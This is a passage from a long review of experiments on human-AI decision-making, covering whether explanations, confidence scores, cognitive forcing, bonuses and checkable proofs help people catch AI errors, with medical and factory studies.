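Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which people can use existing knowledge to spot possible errors from an explanation. They can judge relevance, or whether the model used information that bears on the answer. If a highlight shows that a prediction about reoffending rests on the defendant's race, a person may suspect the prediction is wrong. They can also judge mechanism, or whether the model used the information in a valid way. Education is relevant to reoffending, but someone who believes that it makes reoffending less likely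 will doubt a model that predicts reoffending because the defendant is well educated.

Both judgements are only as reliable as the beliefs behind them. The paper's example of irrelevant information is the word "Chicago" in a hotel review, but that word does help to identify fakes. People who rejected the classifier's answer because it relied on "Chicago" would often have rejected a correct answer.

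Explanations can also change people's beliefs and therefore how they judge later cases, for example when a reader works out why "Chicago" points to a fake.

### The income experiment

Chen and colleagues tested how beliefs affect people's use of explanations by asking 242 online workers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker judged eight invented profiles, which gave only an age and a level of education. Every profile described either a person in their twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties who had left education after middle school. A simulated AI gave an answer and highlighted either age or education as the reason.

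For 106 of the workers, the researchers replaced the names of the two details with "feature A" and "feature B". These workers had little information to judge by, and they agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names.

The size of that gap depends on how the researchers built the profiles. They made half of the AI's answers clash with what most people believe about income. Someone who held those beliefs and ignored the AI would have agreed with it on four of the eight profiles. The workers who saw "feature A" and "feature B" had almost no basis for rejecting the AI's answers, yet they rejected 29% of them, whereas the alien in the proof would have accepted them all.

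The researchers then looked at the 70 workers who saw the real names and believed, as the experiment assumed, that income rises with age and education and that education matters more.

| AI's answer | Highlighted reason | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate earns more, older person earns less | Education | 90.7% |
| Graduate earns more, older person earns less | Age | 83.6% |
| Graduate earns less, older person earns more | Age | 25.0% |
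| Graduate earns less, older person earns more | Education | 22.1% |

Comparing the first two rows tests the effect of the explanation, because the AI's answers are the same and only the reason differs. Highlighting age makes no sense there, since being young should point to a lower income. Agreement fell by about seven percentage points, which is statistically significant but amounts to only 10 judgements out of 140. Agreement depended far more on whether the answer itself seemed right, which changed it by almost 60 points or more.

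The experiment measured whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they detected real errors. The profiles were fictional, so there were no true incomes to compare with the AI's answers. The results support the claim that people reject an AI more readily when its reasons conflict with their beliefs. If those beliefs were wrong, the same habit would make their decisions worse. The researchers say that the experiment does not directly validate the theorems.

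### How shared errors limit a team

Human knowledge makes complementary performance possible, but the size of the possible gain depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong about the same cases. Researchers measure this with error correlation, which is zero when the two make errors independently and rises as they share more of them. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the error correlation, then:

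*P*(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

In the invented example from the start, the AI was wrong on 20 of 100 cases and the person on 30. Both were wrong on 12, so their errors had a correlation of about 0.33, and a perfect chooser between their answers scored 88. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6 cases and the perfect chooser would score 94. At a correlation of about 0.76, the person would make every error the AI makes, and even a perfect chooser could not beat the AI.

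In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues modelled how to combine a person's answer and confidence with an AI's, and derived conditions under which such a pair beats a team of people or a team of AI systems. Low error correlation was necessary but not sufficient. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to find the exact limit. They considered every method that uses only the two answers and the two levels of confidence, and derived a threshold of error correlation above which none beats the better member. They then compared this threshold with data from 4,000 pairings of a person and an image classifier. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

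These data fit the idea that shared errors shrink the gain, but the threshold is unreliable. For two members who are each 80% accurate, the published formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The paper's own example uses 0.8 instead, a shortcut that holds only for members who do little better than guessing. The threshold also fails in the paper's own model, where two equally accurate members can improve at any correlation below 1 by averaging their evidence, because this cancels some of the noise they do not share.

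### When the person does not know how good the AI is

A person who knew exactly how the AI's errors relate to their own could benefit from any new information it provided. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies the more common situation in which the person does not know how accurate the AI is. It examines when the person can be certain that using the AI's advice will not make their estimates worse and may improve them. Meeting this standard would guarantee augmentation, but not complementary performance.

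If the AI's answers have at least some known minimum relation to the truth, negatively correlated errors are enough. When the person guesses too high, the AI then tends to guess too low, so a small adjustment towards the AI is safe. With positively correlated errors, the guarantee holds only if

*γ* < *δ* × (the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise)

where *γ* is the largest amount of shared error that the person thinks possible, and *δ* is the weakest relation to the truth that the AI might have. The more errors they share, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person.

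In practice, human and model errors were positively correlated. On 7,383 human forecasts of future events, the correlation with the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models was 0.96. On 43 social science experiments whose results people and models had tried to predict, it was 0.22. Byun and Wilder tried prompts that told the model to look for what others had missed or to argue against the obvious view. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative, and the gain was small.

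People can also use good advice badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, split the effect of an AI's advice into two parts:

benefit = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

A perfect reasoner never does worse with advice, but a real doctor might not realise that an AI's diagnosis already takes account of a blood test, and so count the test twice. Amin and colleagues show that whether the AI helps depends on how much its information overlaps with the doctor's. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With a great deal of overlap, the better of the two should decide alone.

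If AI systems keep improving and people get no better at using them, the AI alone eventually wins at every level of overlap.

### Knowing which member to believe

As Campagner and colleagues report, Peng and colleagues proved in 2025 that a rule based only on each member's overall accuracy cannot, in general, beat both members of a human-AI team. The person therefore needs some sign of which member is right in each case, which an explanation is supposed to provide.

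Campagner and colleagues give a general condition for beating the AI, which also covers people who change an answer that they and the AI had agreed on:

right overrides − wrong overrides > agreed right answers spoiled − agreed wrong answers repaired

This only restates that the team gets more cases right than the AI does, but it shows where a team gains and loses. In one study, 21 specialists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips. They overrode the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They also corrected 245 wrong answers that they and the AI had shared, and changed 173 right answers to wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% alone and 73% for the AI.

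The repaired answers matter because a perfect chooser could not have produced them. Ferrario and colleagues make a similar point about tasks with more than two options, where a person and an AI who exchange information may reach an answer that neither had proposed. A team could therefore exceed the limits that apply to choosing between two answers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the definition of complementarity to several people and systems, where the result can depend on who sees whose answer first.

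Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies, including the bowel study. Three showed complementary performance, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right. The researchers call this a dominance trap and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A simpler reason may be that when the AI is usually right, the person is wrong in most disagreements.

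Even successful human-AI teams miss most of the possible gain. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses three tasks from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which teams beat both the person and the AI. The teams achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the gain possible for someone who always knew when to overrule the AI. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone.

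## Reviews, exam questions and mazes: tasks people can check for themselves

The experiment in which human-AI teams beat both the person and the AI alone used tasks that most adults can do without training. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,626 online workers. Some decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and others answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Judging beer reviews is an emulation task, because readers can usually tell whether the writer liked the beer. The LSAT questions are harder, but they test reasoning from a short text, and a patient reader can often work out the answer.

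People doing these tasks can check the AI's answer against their own judgement, which readers of the fake hotel reviews could hardly do. But checking takes effort, and much of the research on such tasks is about when people make that effort.

### An AI about as accurate as the person

Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier studies, including the fake-review studies, in which explanations improved people's accuracy. None of the eight showed complementary performance, and the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI would be about as accurate as people working alone.

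If a person and an AI are equally accurate, there are as many cases where only the person is right as cases where only the AI is right. So unless they make exactly the same errors, someone who chooses well when they disagree can beat both. Overriding the AI is also less risky when it is less accurate. If it is right 65% of the time, overriding it improves on its accuracy as long as the correction rate is more than about 1.9 times the underreliance rate.

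The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right (84%), 42 of the 50 book reviews (84%), and 13 of the 20 LSAT questions (65%). In pilot studies, people working without the AI scored 87%, 85% and 67%. Workers learned the correct answer after each case. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

One group for each task worked alone. All the others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, given as a percentage. Some of these groups also saw an explanation:

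- Highlighted words that supported the AI's answer.
- Highlighted words for both possible answers, in two colours.
- An "adaptive" version, which supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and showed both sides when it was low.

For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments instead of using highlights, because no program they tried could write reasonable arguments. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

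On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. On the book reviews and the LSAT, seeing the answer and confidence raised accuracy by 2.2% and 20.1%, respectively, over people working alone. Every group that saw the AI's answers showed complementary performance, but no explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the answer and confidence.

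On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of only the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more likely to accept the answer either way, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people were 5% more accurate if they saw highlights for its answer than if they saw only its confidence. Most people found these errors easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers learned from them to rely less on the AI.

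### Why confidence was hard to beat

People could already tell from the AI's confidence where most of its errors were. In each set of reviews, the 25 answers with the highest confidence included only one error, while the other 25 included seven. Someone who accepted all the high-confidence answers and judged the other reviews without the AI's help, with the usual 82% accuracy, would score about 89%. People who saw the AI's confidence got the same score on the beer reviews.

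This calculation assumes that the low-confidence reviews are no harder than average for people, and it doesn't prove that workers used this method, though some described something like it. Of the 409 workers whose comments the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned using the AI's confidence, including 24 who tended to accept the answer when the confidence was above a certain threshold. Only 17 said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while more used them to skim the review faster.

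The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But to gain from this, people had to get those cases right themselves, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They reached a compatible conclusion, that the explanations contained little information about the right answer that people were not already using. Someone who has understood a review learns little from seeing its most negative words highlighted in colour.

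### Highlights on toxic comments

An AI can also be much less accurate than the person. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, argued that a useful explanation must let people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. They chose comments that their model often got wrong, so that people would have plenty of mistakes to overturn.

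The comments came from discussions between Wikipedia editors. First, 108 workers judged whether comments were toxic, with 54 rating each comment. Another 480 workers then guessed what share of those raters had called each comment toxic, choosing from four bands such as 25% to 50%. The model predicted the right band for only 37.5% of the comments. It would have scored about 86% on a random sample, because most comments are plainly harmless.

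People working alone chose the right band 54.4% of the time. They scored 52.5% with the model's answer and 52.4% when it came with the supposedly toxic words highlighted in red. Two other kinds of highlighting gave almost the same result. None of these differences was significant, but the model's answer affected what people chose. They agreed with it 43.2% of the time when they couldn't see it and 53.5% when they could. As a result, they did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

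Highlights also changed the kind of mistake people made. When workers saw highlights without the model's answer, the share of toxic comments they mistook for harmless rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, but they were less likely to mistake harmless comments for toxic. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the red words and paid less attention to the rest. If the model missed an insult, the comment might have no red words, and people seldom questioned their absence.

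The clearest benefit was speed. Seeing the model's answer added almost two seconds per comment, and the highlights removed this delay.

Workers could already see that a comment contained a swear word. They had to estimate how many readers would mind, and the highlight did not help with that. Written explanations can provide more of the reasoning people need. In a study with over 450 participants, *BiasX* (2023) found that explanations spelling out the prejudice a post implied helped people spot subtly toxic posts. A reader who has missed an insinuation can often recognise it once it is stated, and can then judge whether the post implies it.

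### Mazes and the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that so many explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, it gives them no new reason to check.

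They tested this account with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also showed its path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error.

The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. In the easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), the path made no difference to overreliance. In the medium ones (25 by 25), there was no clear difference. In the hard ones (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis found they were also more accurate overall.

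For the second study, another 170 people saw the path written as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but readers had to trace each step themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no path.

The third study made errors in the hard mazes easier to see. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped at the wall it was about to cross. For 15 others, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong answer. This group is very small, and the design needs a system that can detect when its own path breaks the rules, in which case the system could withhold the answer instead.

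In the fourth study, each of 114 people did some hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

The table shows the main estimates on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means more overreliance in the first condition named, and the evidence for a difference is clear where the whole interval is above zero.

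| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze or easy maze, answer only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Answer only or highlighted path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Answer only or highlighted path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Answer only or highlighted path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path or highlighted path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
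| Written path or highlighted path, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Low bonus or high bonus, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Seventy-six participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The credits offered with the explanation rose or fell after each choice until they settled near the point where the person had no preference. On average, people would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

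### When checking is worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a simple mathematical model of the choice between accepting an answer and solving the problem alone. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *h* the chance that the person would be right alone, *λ* the cost of the effort, and *s* the stakes, meaning the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. A person who cares only about the expected payoff accepts the AI's answer if

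*p* ≥ *h* − *λ*/*s*

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, the effort of working it out is equivalent to losing 2 points, and the person would be right 90% of the time. They then do at least as well by accepting the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 90%, the person will overrely on it even though they know exactly how accurate it is.

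An explanation adds a third option. Suppose that at a cost of *k* it lets the person find out for certain whether the answer is right, and that they solve the problem themselves if it is wrong. Checking then pays better than accepting if

*k* < (1 − *p*)(*hs* − *λ*)

With the same numbers and an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking an answer is worthwhile if the effort amounts to less than 1.4 points. Tracing a written path might take about as much effort as solving the maze, or 2 points, so the person would keep accepting answers without checking. Checking a highlighted path might take only half a point of effort, so they would do it. An easy maze takes so little effort to solve that people solve it anyway, so there is little overreliance for an explanation to reduce.

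Under the same formula, people have less reason to check as AI systems improve. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if people value the effort it takes at less than 0.35 points, a quarter of the earlier limit. As errors become rarer, people may stop reading explanations that they check today, unless the stakes rise or checking gets easier.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

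In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. On this view, it matters little whether an explanation accurately describes how the model works. A path through a maze is just as useful if the AI found the exit by some other method and drew the path afterwards.

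They compare a good explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. It may be hard to colour a large map in three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border. A check that can confirm an answer may not be able to rule one out. An error in one colouring does not show that no correct colouring exists, and a maze path that crosses a wall does not rule out another path to the same exit. This did not matter in the maze studies, because the AI's path crossed a wall only when its exit was wrong.

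Even a poor AI can help if people can verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, while a person working alone is right 80%. If the person can recognise every right answer and sorts the rest alone, the team scores 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%, or 82%.

Most explanations in experiments only show what influenced the model. They can reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that more often, a wrong answer has a plausible explanation, so people accept it, or a correct answer has a bad explanation, so people reject it.

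Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that in 24 of these, the explanations did not allow verification. Twenty-one of the 24 showed no complementary performance, and the other three showed it without needing the explanations. In the remaining five, including the mazes, the explanations did allow verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Decisions by people who had not seen the results would be stronger evidence. In many of the 24 negative cases, the AI was also far more accurate than the person, which makes complementary performance unlikely with any explanation. As Guo and colleagues have argued, a warning can also improve decisions without verifying anything.

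A fairer test keeps the reasoning the same and makes it easier to check. Nguyen (2025) did this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, where 125 people looked for errors in a language model's solutions to maths problems. They detected 73.5% of the errors with ordinary written steps, 80.6% when they could step through the same kind of reasoning interactively, and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps. This supports the idea that ease of checking matters, although detecting an error is only part of giving a better final answer.

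In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural setting, in which 23 experienced quiz players formed teams with AI systems and competed in 24 matches. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates along with their confidence and explanations, and then agreed on a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone.

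Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. An expert who cannot recall a name may still be able to check that it fits the clues. But players also trusted explanations that contained quotations or looked similar to the question, though these features were poor signs that the answer was right. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did about as well as chance.

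These results come from favourable conditions. The question writers deliberately covered the weaknesses of both people and AI, and the systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Besides making explanations easier to check, designers can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Doctors use checklists and pauses for this purpose, and psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with an AI's advice:

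- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- People gave their own answer first and could then change it.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on its confidence. The table gives the results for the first step, picking out the ingredient to replace.

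| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the correction rate, but people without any AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as with immediate advice. Judging from these averages, people in the forcing groups did somewhat worse where the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Forcing seems to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. None of the groups came close to the AI's accuracy of 75%.

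People also tended to dislike the forcing designs, even though these helped them, and rated them as more complex. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that leads people to miss more errors.

The benefits also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, among people who enjoy effort, forcing raised the share who correctly chose both the ingredient and its replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient alone.

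Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI advice in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. More time to think may not help people much if they have no good way to work out the answer.

### Paying people to do their own work

In the maze study, a bonus for right answers reduced overreliance. Holstein and colleagues tried a bonus for working independently. They gave 180 people five minutes to name the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 options. People saw the AI's answer and confidence, then accepted that answer or gave their own.

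One group earned six pence for each right answer. A second earned three pence, plus another three if they chose to solve the case themselves. A third earned three pence, plus six for solving a case themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every case | Bonus at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
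| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer directly, but accuracy barely changed. Many people clicked "solve" and then gave the answer they had just seen. Some may have reached the same answer themselves, but others said they did it for the money.

The targeted bonus looked better on the ten images that people usually find easier than the AI does, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The researchers also report a statistically significant overall gain, but it is only about a tenth of the usual variation between people. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally be impossible to distinguish from chance. Their result depends on a weighting method that seems to treat the data as much more precise than data from 60 people per group can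 be.

People who received the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images, an average of 23.6 compared with 25.4 for people without a bonus.

### Whether people read explanations at all

All of this assumes that people read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that people often don't read it. They asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

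To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling people to choose the wrong answer. But 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed the instruction. The researchers first thought their data were useless, but people's decisions were reasonable. Among the 283 people they analysed, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, close to the AI's 73%. People who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer.

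People probably read more than the hidden instruction suggests, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

People who read less when the AI agrees with them save time, but they correct almost none of the errors they share with it. In the quiz matches, Gor and colleagues found that when one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

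People spent more time on longer explanations and changed their minds more often, but not always for the better. When people with no experience of AI saw text explanations and disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Predicting who will drop out is a discovery task, so even careful readers had little to check the text against, and reading more would not necessarily have led to better decisions.

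### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers an extreme case of answers that are easy to verify. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. A person or an AI writes a statement and a proof, and a small core program tests whether every step follows from the accepted rules. The reader can rely on this check regardless of who or what produced the proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines and is too difficult for the reader to find or follow.

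This removes most of the difficulties people had with highlights and written arguments. Running the check takes the reader almost no effort, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result. Even the alien from the formal argument, who knows nothing about the subject, could run the program and learn that the proof is valid.

The alien could not tell whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list would be useless, but a proof that it meets this requirement would be valid, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

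Wrong answers can often pass a check when a task is defined by a few examples instead of a full statement. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an AI system for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new case. The system wrote its proposed rules as programs, so a computer could check them against the examples. It found rules that fitted all the examples in 106 of 120 puzzles, but solved at most 68. In at least 38 puzzles, therefore, a rule passed the check but was not the one the puzzle's designers intended.

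With a formal proof, the reader has to check the statement instead of the proof. This usually saves a lot of work. The sorting requirement, for example, takes two lines to state, and anyone who knows what sorting means can notice if one is missing. But in advanced mathematics, a short statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether they are the right ones.

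## Clinicians, inspectors and parole decisions

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Professionals should be better able to use an explanation, because they have the kind of knowledge that Chen, Feng and colleagues argue people need to spot an error. A doctor who sees that an AI based a pneumonia diagnosis on the patient's ribs should know that something has gone wrong.

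### A biased model whose heatmaps showed the bias

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment on this question in the medical journal *JAMA*. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part, from 13 US states, read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the body with enough oxygen. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The clinicians judged each separately because a patient can have more than one.

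The clinicians diagnosed two patients alone and then six with an AI that scored each disease from 0 to 100. For three of the six, the AI was an ordinary, reasonably accurate model. For the other three, one of its scores followed a false rule that the researchers had planted. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three versions:

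- The model gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The model gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The model gave a high COPD score to every patient whose chest X-ray the researchers had put through an image filter.

About half of the clinicians saw only the scores. For scores above 50, the others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most affected the score. With the biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, give the example of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have worked out that the pneumonia score depended on the patient's age, ignored the score, and relied on the symptoms and test results instead.

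The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports how it changed with each kind of help:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, scores only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, scores and heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, scores and heatmaps | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect from a model that gives high scores too often.

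Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the heatmaps made the fault obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the model. They may have done so because the heatmap did not contradict the diagnosis. An 85-year-old who is struggling to breathe may well have pneumonia, and a patch of colour over a bone doesn't rule it out. To catch the error, the clinician had to infer from the patch that the model was faulty, and then disregard a score that seemed plausible.

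The experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for the profession. Clinicians with real patients might look more carefully. But the result matters for regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to show its reasoning so that clinicians can review it, and clinicians in this experiment still made the errors when they could do so.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

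Heatmaps worked much better in a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers saw only the score, while others, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the places where the board looked different from a faultless one.

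The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion.

A worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless items that people passed and the share of faulty ones that they caught.

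| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| AI's right answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| AI's wrong answers corrected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both groups had significantly higher balanced accuracy with heatmaps, and neither took longer. But only the factory workers got better at correcting the AI's errors. The radiologists improved because they accepted more of its correct answers, and so raised fewer false alarms about healthy lungs. They corrected slightly fewer of its errors with heatmaps than without.

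The correction rates come from very few images. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five boards and five X-rays, so the difference in correction rates between the two groups of radiologists amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist.

The AI's own balanced accuracy was 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, slightly below what people achieved with heatmaps. If every image counts equally, people still did better than the AI on the boards but much worse on the X-rays, where they got about 79% right compared with the AI's 90%. The radiologists caught more lesions than the AI, but they also called many more healthy lungs diseased. That may be a sensible tradeoff in medicine, where missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

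Everyone in both experiments worked with the AI, so Senoner and colleagues can show that a heatmap is better than a score alone, but not that the radiologists needed the AI.

### What people could check by looking

The heatmap highlighted a particular spot on the circuit board, where a worker could see whether a part was missing or the AI had reacted to a speck of dust. This check takes about as little effort as tracing a highlighted path through a maze. It also takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7-point gain for factory workers.

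A radiologist can easily look at a highlighted spot on an X-ray, but deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion is the difficult part. The heatmap shows where to look, and the radiologist still has to make that decision. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians could see from the heatmap that the model had used the wrong part of the image, but not whether the patient had pneumonia.

| | Circuit boards | Lung lesions | Respiratory failure, biased model |
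|---|---|---|---|
| What the heatmap marked | Differences from a faultless board | Areas behind the AI's score | Areas unrelated to the disease |
| What the user could see there | Whether the board had a fault | A shadow that might be a lesion | That the model had used the wrong area |
| The AI's errors | Five among 200 boards | Five among 50 X-rays | A false rule about one group of patients |
| Effect on errors | People corrected more | People corrected slightly fewer | No significant effect |

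The errors also differed in kind. The factory AI's errors were close to random from the worker's point of view, since dust or a change of light can cause one on any board. There is no rule to learn, so the worker has to check every board, and a quick check is always worth making. The biased model's errors were systematic, so anyone who discovered the rule about age could have discounted the pneumonia score for every patient over 80 without looking at another heatmap.

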